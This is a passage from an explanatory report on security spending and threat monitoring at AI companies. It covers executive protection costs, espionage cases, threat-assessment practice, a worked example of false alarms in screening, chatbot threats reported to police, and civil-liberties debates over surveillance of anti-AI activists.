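But Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January and are numbered by the year in which they end. Nearly all of fiscal 2025, which ended on January 26, 2025, fell in 2024. For that fiscal year, Nvidia reported $3.57 million of "all other compensation" for Huang, which is close to the article's $3.5 million. In the latest year, this category consists almost entirely of security. If the article's "2023" were the calendar year, it would fall almost entirely in fiscal 2024, when the category came to $2.49 million, far more than the article's $690,000. The article therefore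 almost certainly uses fiscal years, and its $690,000 dates mostly from 2022.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Mostly covers | Huang's "all other compensation" | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | $2.49 million | |
| 2025 | 2024 | $3.57 million | Up 43% |
| 2026 | 2025 | $4.05 million | Up 13% |

With the dates corrected, most of the growth in spending came before Thompson's death, which happened less than eight weeks before fiscal 2025 ended. Spending rose more slowly in the year after the killing. During 2023 and 2024, Nvidia became one of the world's most valuable companies and Huang became a celebrity, which probably explains more of the increase than any one crime. In its *2026 Annual Report*, Nvidia cites his "exceptionally high public profile and prominence".

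#### The S&P 500

Equilar's figures show how common such spending has become outside the technology industry. Chen (2026), in *Early Look*, used documents filed by April 7, 2026, to count the S&P 500 companies that reported security benefits for at least some executives.

| Year | Median value at companies with security benefits | Change in median from the year before | Share of companies reporting them |
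|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $55,228 | | 23.6% |
| 2022 | $70,266 | Up 27% | 25.4% |
| 2023 | $99,655 | Up 42% | 28.0% |
| 2024 | $108,714 | Up 9% | 33.5% |
| 2025 | $130,468 | Up 20% | 37.8% |

If a guard cost $50 an hour, one guard on duty day and night would cost about $438,000 a year, more than the median sum. A typical company is therefore probably paying for an alarm system, some monitoring and occasional guards or drivers. Anthropic spent more than 20 times the median on protecting Dario Amodei.

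Estimates of how many companies provide security vary widely. A later Equilar count put the 2025 share at 39.7%, and it probably differs from the early count because more companies had filed by then. The investment company Blackstone was the biggest spender in the early count, at nearly $13.5 million, because Meta had not yet filed. A review published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance found that 25% of chief executives in the index received personal and home security, up from 18% a year earlier. Pay Governance put the share at 54%, up from 35%.

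Pay Governance reports a higher share for chief executives alone than Equilar reports for any executive. This would be impossible if both firms had counted the same things at the same companies, so Pay Governance probably uses a broader definition of security. All three sources report a rise. Better reporting may account for part of it, because the SEC has been checking whether companies disclose these benefits properly, and The Advisors' Blog notes that disclosures have improved.

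The SEC is considering whether companies should still have to disclose executive security as a "perk". Many companies would welcome a change because they argue that security is a business expense. But if they no longer had to report it, outsiders could not tell whether spending rose after threats.

### What Anthropic told investors about threats

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to their business. Anthropic wrote in its filing that "heightened public attention on AI has increased physical and informational security risks". It said it had experienced "threats to employee safety" and attempts to obtain confidential information.

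Lawyers include almost every imaginable danger in these documents because shareholders can sue over a risk that the company hid. A warning that something might happen is therefore weak evidence that it is likely. A statement that something has happened is much better evidence, since a company could face serious consequences for inventing it. Anthropic's statement makes it very likely that its staff had received threats, but Lin notes that the company did not say when. It also did not say what the people who made the threats wanted.

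The board gave fuller reasons for protecting the Amodeis. A security firm studied the risks to both in 2025. According to Dina, the board relied on that study and on rising media attention when it found "bona fide business-related, heightened security concerns". This is the most direct link between news coverage and protection that any AI developer has disclosed. But media attention includes profiles, product news and reports of the founders' wealth as well as warnings of extinction, so the protection may be linked mostly to the founders' fame.

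Nvidia uses nearly the same phrase, a "bona fide business-oriented security concern". The wording comes from US tax rules. An executive may owe less tax on transport provided for security if the employer can show a specific danger and has a suitable security program. Boards therefore have a financial reason to find that such a concern exists, although the rules require the danger to be real.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors could therefore learn from the filing that the company's staff had received threats and that the company shared the fear behind at least some hostility to AI developers. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a further warning, about hostile governments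 rather than violent individuals, that Anthropic's views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

OpenAI has disclosed much less. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company filed for its own share sale confidentially, so the public cannot use the filing to see what it spends on guards. There is no public figure for the cost of protecting Altman, although he was the target of the most serious known alleged attack on an AI executive.

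### Spies and insiders

AI developers also have secrets that foreign governments and competitors would like to steal. The most valuable are model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The thief might be a hacker, a visitor or an employee, and may have nothing against AI.

Constantin describes several measures as defenses against espionage. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walls off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that include monitoring its own staff. Meta's superintelligence laboratory has its own building. Other employees cannot enter it and even senior vice presidents need permission to visit, so the restriction is clearly not meant to stop protesters.

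Former intelligence officers at AI companies may be hired to deal with activists or to look for disloyal employees. Anthropic monitors activists, according to The American Prospect. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security, a title that covers both kinds of work. The appointment came three months before the alleged threat that led to the lockdown, so it was not a response to that threat.

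The best-known insider case became public on October 13, 2026, when the Justice Department said federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. He has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the news site Ifeng. Nothing made public suggests he objected to AI or wanted to hurt anyone.

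OpenAI said its recent actions showed that its security program identifies risks and responds decisively. A surveillance camera recorded the man who allegedly planted the device, and the footage became part of the charging document. But several former employees told Reuters they were not surprised by the discovery, because staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI had already reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August to improve the security of its systems, according to one person familiar with the matter.

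When a company limits who can see its research, its staff may work more slowly. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders care more about moving fast than about being secure. Hiring a driver for the chief executive does not delay a new model, so a company racing its competitors may find it easier to protect its leaders than its research.

Espionage and physical danger can also overlap. Prosecutors say the engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and travel plans are useful to both spies and attackers. US authorities have charged a Russian with stalking employees of the software company Palantir, in a case that Constantin treats as state espionage. Anthropic told investors that people with false identities had tried to get jobs there, and the man who allegedly threatened employees' children had also applied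 under a false identity. Better checks on applicants would help against both spies and people who threaten staff.

### Which danger each measure answers

The timing of a security measure, the company's stated reasons and the kind of person the measure could stop help show why the company adopted it. The table covers these three points for the main examples.

| Measure | Date | Most likely cause | Strength of the evidence |
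|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's guards and allowance | By 2018 | His fame and anger at Facebook | Strong that fear of AI was not the cause |
| Most of the growth in Nvidia's spending | Before 2025 | Huang's growing prominence | Moderate |
| Round-the-clock security at Anthropic | 2024 | Unclear | Weak |
| OpenAI's advice to hide badges and logos | November 2025 | An alleged threat linked to AI | Strong |
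| Larger security programs at companies in other industries | 2024 and 2025 | Partly Thompson's killing | Moderate |
| Security for Anthropic's finance chief | 2026 | Attention to AI and the coming share sale | Weak |
| Closed laboratories and monitoring of staff | 2025 and 2026 | Espionage and insiders | Strong |

The effect of Thompson's killing is clearest outside technology. Edison International, a California electricity company, raised its security spending from $94,276 in 2024 to more than $4.5 million in 2025. Chen reports that the increase followed both the killing and the Los Angeles wildfires, so the killing was only one of two causes. Medtronic, which makes medical devices, and the retailers Walmart and TJX have also reported security benefits for executives for the first time in recent years, which hostility to AI developers would not explain.

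Thompson's killing does not explain the whole trend either. Equilar found that the share of companies with security benefits rose by 4.4 percentage points from 2021 to 2023 and by 9.8 points over the next two years. More than half of the second increase came in 2024, and Thompson died four weeks before the year ended. Some boards, such as Chipotle's, reacted within those weeks, but others had probably decided earlier. The median value of the benefits grew fastest in 2023, by 42%, although medians can be misleading because companies that start small programs pull them down.

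Most of the spending that AI developers have disclosed came too early to be a reaction to the threats that became public in 2026. Anthropic's figures cover 2025, before the attack on Altman's home, Jacob Coxon's resignation, and the August case in which a user of its chatbot claimed to have Amodei "in his sights" and later said he had been joking. The 2026 figures will be more informative, but they will reflect both these events and Anthropic's share sale, which made its leaders more prominent and probably much richer.

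Some companies also face threats because they use AI, whether or not they develop it. The chief executive of WiseTech Global, an Australian maker of logistics software, received a handwritten threat of violence against his family after the company announced nearly 2,000 job cuts that it attributed to AI. Any protection that followed would be a response to hostility linked to AI, but the threat was evidently about lost jobs rather than fear of human extinction.

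### Does protection work?

There is little direct evidence that any of these measures prevents harm, and most of the people who recommend them also sell them. The Harris Poll surveyed 303 senior American business leaders in April 2026 for Crisis24, a company that provides executive protection. All of them described their company's crisis planning as proactive, but 93% also said their company had missed warning signs of a crisis or disruption. This suggests that executives' confidence in their plans is a poor guide to how well the plans work, but it does not show that buying more protection would help.

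Nobody was hurt in the attack on Altman's home, and the guards there and at OpenAI's headquarters may have prevented something much worse. But their presence did not deter the attacker, and nobody knows what would have happened without them, so the attack does not clearly show how well guards protect staff.

Statistics can't show whether protection works either, because attacks are so rare. Suppose that each chief executive in the S&P 500 had a one in 1,000 chance of being attacked in a given year, and that protection cut this chance in half. If 250 of them had protection and 250 did not, there would be, on average, one attack on the protected group every eight years and one on the unprotected group every four. Researchers would need decades of records to distinguish that difference from luck. Companies also give the most protection to the people in the most danger, so protected executives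 might suffer more attacks than unprotected ones even if their guards were very effective.

Better evidence comes from a 1993 study by the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler of how terrorists had responded to new security measures. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell, but assassinations of officials away from the embassies rose.

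These results suggest that physical barriers can protect a particular place, and that some attackers then look for another target. The comparison is imperfect because organized groups may be better at switching targets than a lone actor fixated on one person. But if some attackers switch, a company that protects only its most famous executives could shift some of the danger to its other staff.

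## How companies and police look for threats

Guards can respond only once someone turns up, so large companies also try to identify people who might pose a threat in advance. Anthropic, the best-documented case among AI developers, searches public posts, keeps files on people whose conduct it considers worrying and reports some users of its chatbot to the police. Police analysts in New York, Philadelphia and elsewhere have begun watching for hostility to AI more generally. Even careful screening flags mostly innocent people, because nearly everyone who writes something hostile is harmless.

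### From a message to a file

AI developers do not publish their full procedures for handling threats, but Anthropic's job postings describe the main parts of the work. These seem to follow the usual practice of corporate security teams.

A case usually starts with a message or report, such as an angry email, a remark an employee overheard, or a warning from outsiders like the calls Stop AI made about Sam Kirchner. Companies also search for threats themselves. The person hired through Anthropic's *Protective Intelligence Specialist* posting would monitor public sources, social media and the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach with software that hides their identity.

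Next, an analyst decides how urgent the case is, a step called triage. A message that names a person, a place and a time is more urgent than a general wish for AI executives to suffer. If someone may already be on the way, the company calls the police at once. Analysts can set most insults aside after a quick look.

If doubts remain, the company opens a file on the writer, whom security staff call a person of interest. They try to find out the person's identity and grievance, and whether the person has written before or has a history of violence. Anthropic's specialist would lead these investigations and judge the "credibility and severity" of threats to executives and other staff.

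In behavioral threat assessment, assessors then track the person's conduct over time, because a threat alone is a poor guide to whether someone will attack. In 1999 Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil published a US Secret Service study of 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans, or whom police had caught near a target with a weapon. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. Assessors therefore look for steps toward an attack, such as buying a weapon, visiting the target's office, studying the target's movements or telling a friend about a plan.

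In its job posting, Anthropic asks for experience with the WAVR-21, a guide to 21 factors in workplace violence. The factors include motive, access to weapons, planning, isolation and recent losses, as well as anything that might hold the person back from violence. Assessors use the guide to organize their judgment rather than simply adding up a score. It works best when colleagues and managers know the person well, and assessors cannot answer most of its questions about a stranger who has only sent messages.

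Guards are trained to worry about strangers who approach a chief executive in public, but a stranger may have a lawful reason, such as delivering a court document. Hoodline (2025) reports that in November 2025 a public defender affiliated with Stop AI tried to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was onstage in San Francisco.

The company may close the case if the person calms down or turns out to have no means of acting. Otherwise it can keep monitoring the person, ban them from its offices or its service, warn the intended victim, or refer the case to the police. The police can interview the person, arrange an emergency mental health evaluation, or make an arrest. In California, police and employers can also ask a judge to take away someone's guns temporarily.

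The process depends on people reporting what they know. Several people had noticed something worrying about Daniel Moreno-Gama before April 2026, but there is no public report that any of them told OpenAI, so a file on him might have contained very little.

### What Anthropic watches

In July 2026 Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal* that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. The *Journal* also reported that Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents that reached the police. Daniel Boguslaw quoted Anthropic's statement in his September investigation for *The American Prospect*.

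This suggests that the company had noticed some of the right people, but Anthropic has not said how many people were on its list. Finding several of them in later police reports would be strong evidence that the process works if the list had 50 names, but weak evidence if it had 50,000.

Another job posting, Anthropic's *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, describes work divided between two teams. A protective intelligence team assesses individuals and groups who may endanger staff. The other team tracks dangers to the company as a whole, including "terrorism, crime, activism, insider risk" and foreign governments that target AI companies.

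The word "activism" in the posting has drawn the most criticism. A company has ordinary reasons to want to know about a protest outside its offices, since it might block an entrance or close a street. But knowing when and where a protest will happen is very different from keeping records of who attends, and the posting does not make clear which Anthropic intends.

The best public example involves only the time and place of a protest. In a 2025 podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations center, said that Anthropic changed an executive's route during a trip to a major city. Samdesk, a company that detects risks for its clients, had warned Anthropic about an hour ahead that organizers had moved a protest to an earlier time. Ellison said that executives would otherwise have "ran right into the heart of the disruption". In the passages that Boguslaw quotes, Ellison did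 not describe any of the protesters as dangerous.

Boguslaw calls Anthropic's program "pre-crime", a term from a Philip K. Dick story in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. None of the Anthropic employees he quotes used the term. One described the goal as "proactive and predictive and preventative" management of threats, but all threat assessment tries to prevent crimes. A better reason for concern is that the same department deals with both attackers and activists, and outsiders cannot see what rules distinguish between them. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

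### A calculation of false alarms

Suppose 100,000 people write something hostile about an AI company in a year, and five of them intend to harm someone. The company's screening catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, and real screening is probably much less accurate.

| | Intend harm | Do not intend harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | About 1,000 | About 1,004 |
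| Not flagged | 1 | About 98,995 | About 98,996 |
| Total | 5 | 99,995 | 100,000 |

The company has flagged about 1,000 innocent people and four dangerous ones, so a flagged person has about a 1 in 251 chance (0.4%) of intending harm. The chance is this low because so few of the people screened are dangerous. The screening catches 80% of the five dangerous people, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the nearly 100,000 others.

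A closer look at each case can help. If investigators clear 95% of the innocent people and keep all four dangerous ones on the list, 54 people remain, of whom about 7% intend harm. At ten hours a file, this would take five analysts working full time for a year. Fifty innocent people would still be under suspicion, and the investigators would miss a fifth dangerous person, who never had a file.

The company could make its first screening stricter. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless writers, the number of innocent people flagged would fall to about 100, but it might miss three of the five dangerous people. No setting avoids both kinds of error, so the right one depends on what happens to the people flagged. Reading someone's public posts for five minutes does them little harm, but a visit from armed police can do a great deal, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence before each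 more serious step.

Companies also have trouble telling how well their screening works. If none of the 1,004 people attacks anyone, the company may have stopped the four would-be attackers, or they may have changed their minds on their own.

### Threats typed into Claude

Anthropic reported threats against its executives and employees to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which draws on police records reviewed by the *San Francisco Standard*. Five of the nine threats came from conversations with Claude or with Anthropic's customer support service. In all five cases, the company gave police information identifying the user, even when its security staff doubted the threat was credible.

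Three of the cases show how much these threats vary.

| Month | Reported threat | What Anthropic's employee told police | What the user said later |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | A customer in Oklahoma who wanted a refund would come to the office with his pistol | Credible | He was upset, and Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do" |
| July 2026 | A user would bomb the headquarters that afternoon | Not credible | Declined to answer questions, but condemned the damage AI does to neurodivergent people |
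| August 2026 | A user had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights" | Not worried for his own safety, but wanted a record | He was joking |

The man in Oklahoma had spent more than $1,000 on credits for Claude's programming tool and couldn't reach a human support agent. An Anthropic security employee ran a background check and found a criminal history involving violence, though the company has no office in Oklahoma. This is close to recommended practice, since the employee checked the man's past as well as his words.

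The July case is harder to understand. The user told Claude to call 911, and Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic went to the police the next day. Its analyst said he doubted the threat partly because no attack had happened, which he could know only because the threatened afternoon had already passed.

Anthropic told police that the man in the August case "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. But *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the man wrote his messages on a Friday and the company reported them the following Tuesday. The delay suggests that its staff did not see an emergency. Anthropic banned his account, whereas the man in Oklahoma said he still used Claude. Police had not arrested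 the man in the August case by early September.

Anthropic seems to report threats against its staff to the police whether or not its analysts believe them. This is useful because the police may know something the company does not, such as an earlier complaint about the same person. But the company also sends the police some false alarms, along with the users' names.

Anthropic also reports threats against other people to police. *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, October 2026) reported that Florida deputies had arrested a woman who allegedly threatened in a chat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Brinsa gives the sequence of events from her arrest report. She made the threat early on a Saturday and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company contacted law enforcement. She told investigators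 that she used Claude as a diary. Anthropic had not confirmed its role by October 5, when Tech Times UK published *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) cites a report that hers was at least the third such conversation to reach police since August.

Prosecutors charged her with a second-degree felony, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). In Florida, it is a second-degree felony to send a written threat of a mass shooting in a way that lets another person see it. If she was charged under that law, a court may have to decide whether it covers a chat with a machine. The *Counterman* decision raises a similar difficulty, because someone who believes nobody will read her words may not realize they could frighten anyone.

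A threat in a chat can have serious consequences even if it is a joke. For example, police raided the home of a South Korean man who threatened Anthropic's headquarters.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

In OpenAI's best-known case, an 18-year-old allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026 before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but failed to tell the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

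OpenAI said in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then decided whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. The reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

OpenAI then lowered its threshold for notifying authorities. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that the company will now refer imminent and credible threats even if the user does not reveal a target, a method and a time. The Logic quotes OpenAI as saying it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under the new rules. In terms of the calculation above, OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous people and accept more false alarms. It has not published how many more referrals this produced.

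The Tumbler Ridge case concerned danger to the public, and much less is known about how OpenAI assesses threats to its own staff. During the November 2025 lockdown, its security team circulated photographs of Kirchner and said it was still assessing the threat, so it evidently had some process for monitoring a named person.

Meta has long monitored people who threaten it. In 2019 CNBC reported, citing former employees, that Facebook kept a list of people who had threatened the company or its staff. The security team sometimes used location data from Facebook's own apps to check whether someone on the list was near an office. Facebook replied that it took standard measures against credible threats and denied that the team had overstepped. AI developers may know even more about the people who threaten them, since users tell chatbots things they would not post in public.

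In April 2018 a woman who believed that YouTube, which Google owns, was suppressing her videos shot and wounded three people at its headquarters in San Bruno, California, then killed herself. About 11 hours earlier, police in a nearby city had found her asleep in her car, talked to her and seen no reason to detain her. Her father said he had told them she was angry with YouTube, while the police said her family had never suggested she was dangerous. Even a trained officer who talks to an attacker a few hours beforehand may not recognize the danger. Google has said little in public about how it assesses potential attackers today.

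### Police reports on "anti-tech extremism"

Government analysts are also interested in hostility to AI. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* is based on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence.

The most quoted passage comes from New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, not a federal agency. The bureau warned that within five years, disruption from AI could lead to big protests that "devolve into civil unrest" and to violent extremism against technology. The passage is a forecast and does not list past attacks.

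WIRED did not find the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in any public FBI or DHS report or guide on domestic extremism. The two agencies have publicly sorted domestic terrorism into five categories: racial or ethnic violence, violence against government or authority, animal rights and environmental violence, violence over abortion, and everything else. Someone who attacked an AI company out of fear of human extinction would probably fall into the last category. A separate category could help researchers count such attacks, which they cannot do reliably now. But it could also lead officers to link people who have little in common apart from disliking a technology.

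A bulletin from Philadelphia shows how thin the evidence can be. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, the region's fusion center, appears to have produced it on December 4, 2025, two weeks after the OpenAI lockdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which could not independently verify the document, reports that about three of the bulletin's 13 pages covered threats to data centers and that its sources included online news articles and a journal article.

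One example in the bulletin, which The Intercept (2026) published, is a meme posted on a local Facebook account about feeling "morally obligated to sabotage AI data center infrastructure". According to the bulletin, commenters discussed a proposed Amazon data center near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target". The Intercept found other versions of the meme that weren't about any particular site. The comments could have been jokes, but the analysts were right to think that anger over data centers might turn violent, since the shooting at the Indianapolis councilman's home followed four months later.

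WIRED links the reports to National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, which President Trump signed in September 2025. WIRED says the memo directs the Justice Department to target people with "anti-American" views. The memo is about political violence, but it lists hostility to America and to capitalism among the ideas behind it. A campaigner who wants to shut down some of the country's most valuable companies might reasonably worry about being grouped with violent people.

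The FBI said it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other crimes that break federal law or threaten national security, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*. The attorney general's guidelines forbid the bureau to collect information on Americans solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, but agents can still read someone's lawful posts if they have another reason for an investigation.

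### When an attack counts as domestic terrorism

Federal law defines domestic terrorism as a crime that is dangerous to human life, takes place mainly in the United States, and appears intended to intimidate or coerce a civilian population or to influence a government by certain violent or coercive means. Domestic terrorism is not a separate federal crime, so prosecutors charge the underlying offense, such as arson or possessing an illegal weapon. The terrorism label affects which investigators take part and how long the sentence may be.

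Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer sentences for certain listed crimes if the offender intended them to influence or punish a government. A first offender who would normally face a recommended 33 to 41 months in prison can instead face 210 to 262 months. Judges do not have to follow the recommendation, and they cannot exceed the maximum sentence for the crime.

An attack on an AI company does not fit these definitions easily. Someone who wants to frighten an executive into resigning is trying to change a company, not a government. The case for calling it terrorism is stronger if the attacker demands a law or wants to terrify everyone who works on AI. In the latter case, a court would have to decide whether employees of one industry are a "civilian population". That may be why the US attorney in San Francisco attached a condition about motive when he raised domestic terrorism in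 the Moreno-Gama case.

A political grievance may not be enough to support a terrorism charge. In September 2025, a New York state judge dismissed terrorism charges against Luigi Mangione over the killing of Brian Thompson, though the murder case continued. Mangione expressed hatred of the health insurance industry in his writings, but the judge did not think the evidence showed that he intended to coerce the public or the government. New York's law resembles the federal definition of terrorism, but the ruling does not bind federal courts.

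### The civil liberties debate

Paul Hetznecker, a lawyer, told The Intercept that worries about data centers are "legitimate, popular political concerns". He thinks the Philadelphia bulletin dangerously presents lawful activity as a source of something worse. The fusion center did not respond. Critics quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* fear that such reports could lead to peaceful opponents being surveilled and treated as criminals.

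Surveillance can discourage protest even without arrests, because some people will stay at home if they think attending could put their names on file. It may also backfire. Computing reports a warning that aggressive policing could deepen distrust between the authorities and communities that already dislike the technology industry. Earlier movements have turned to sabotage after police treated them harshly, and campaigners have less reason to stay peaceful when they see peaceful protest treated as extremism.

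The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so Anthropic can legally gather public information about its critics that the police might have no good reason to collect. This difference matters less once the company shares its files with the police. The journalist Brian Merchant mocked Anthropic for building a surveillance system to help its executives "avoid contact with the public". His criticism is unfair to a security team that has to deal with real death threats, but the protest that Ellison described was lawful, as far as anyone has reported. Nobody has shown that Anthropic keeps files on people just for attending protests, but the company has published no rule against it.

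Reviewing users' private chats raises a different objection, because many people confide in chatbots as they would in a diary or a therapist. Someone who fears that an angry or suicidal message may bring the police might stop asking for help. Therapists have a related problem, since many American states require or allow them to break confidentiality when a patient threatens an identifiable person. But patients can ask a therapist about the rule, and therapists know their patients far better than a reviewer who reads a few flagged messages.

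American law lets communications providers tell the authorities about an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic uses the same standard when police make an emergency request for a user's data. From July to December 2025, it received no emergency requests. It received two legal demands for chat content and supplied data both times. It also received 20 demands for account information and met seven. These figures count only government requests, not threats that Anthropic reports on its own initiative, so readers could not have learned about the five chat cases from a report of this kind.

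In the August case, Anthropic identified the man but refused to show police his messages, citing its internal policy. Boguslaw objects that the company reported someone for what he had written and then withheld the evidence. Withholding messages gives the user some privacy, since police would normally need a warrant to demand them. But officers must then rely on the company's summary, which may make a joke sound like a plan. The July police report quotes the user's words at length, so Anthropic does not seem to have handled every case the same way.

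Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, or by what standard. He does not think it should have kept quiet about either the August threat or the one in Florida. A spokesperson told the *Standard* that the August report was "our safeguards process working as intended". That does not answer his objection, because outsiders do not know what the process is intended to do. Companies have some reason for secrecy, since a person who knew the exact threshold for reporting could stay just below it. But OpenAI has described its threshold in general terms without revealing how its systems detect threats.

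Legal pressure mostly pushes companies to report more. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the *Standard* that companies face "significant liability" if they stay silent and a crime follows. As people come to hate AI companies more, he added, the companies feel more pressure to report users they know should not be targets. Users have much less power to push back, because someone who spent an hour with the police over a bad joke will seldom sue.

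*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, proposes requiring companies to report clear threats and letting an independent body of experts decide the difficult cases. A legal duty would give users a published rule, but if the law penalized only failures to report, companies would probably report even more of the doubtful cases. The expert body could counteract this over-reporting if it worked quickly. It would also spare a company from judging threats against its own chief executive, which it could hardly do impartially.

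Anthropic could answer part of the objection by publishing how many users it reports to the police each year, how many of their threats its staff believed, and how many led to an arrest. It could do this without waiting for a law or revealing how it detects threats.
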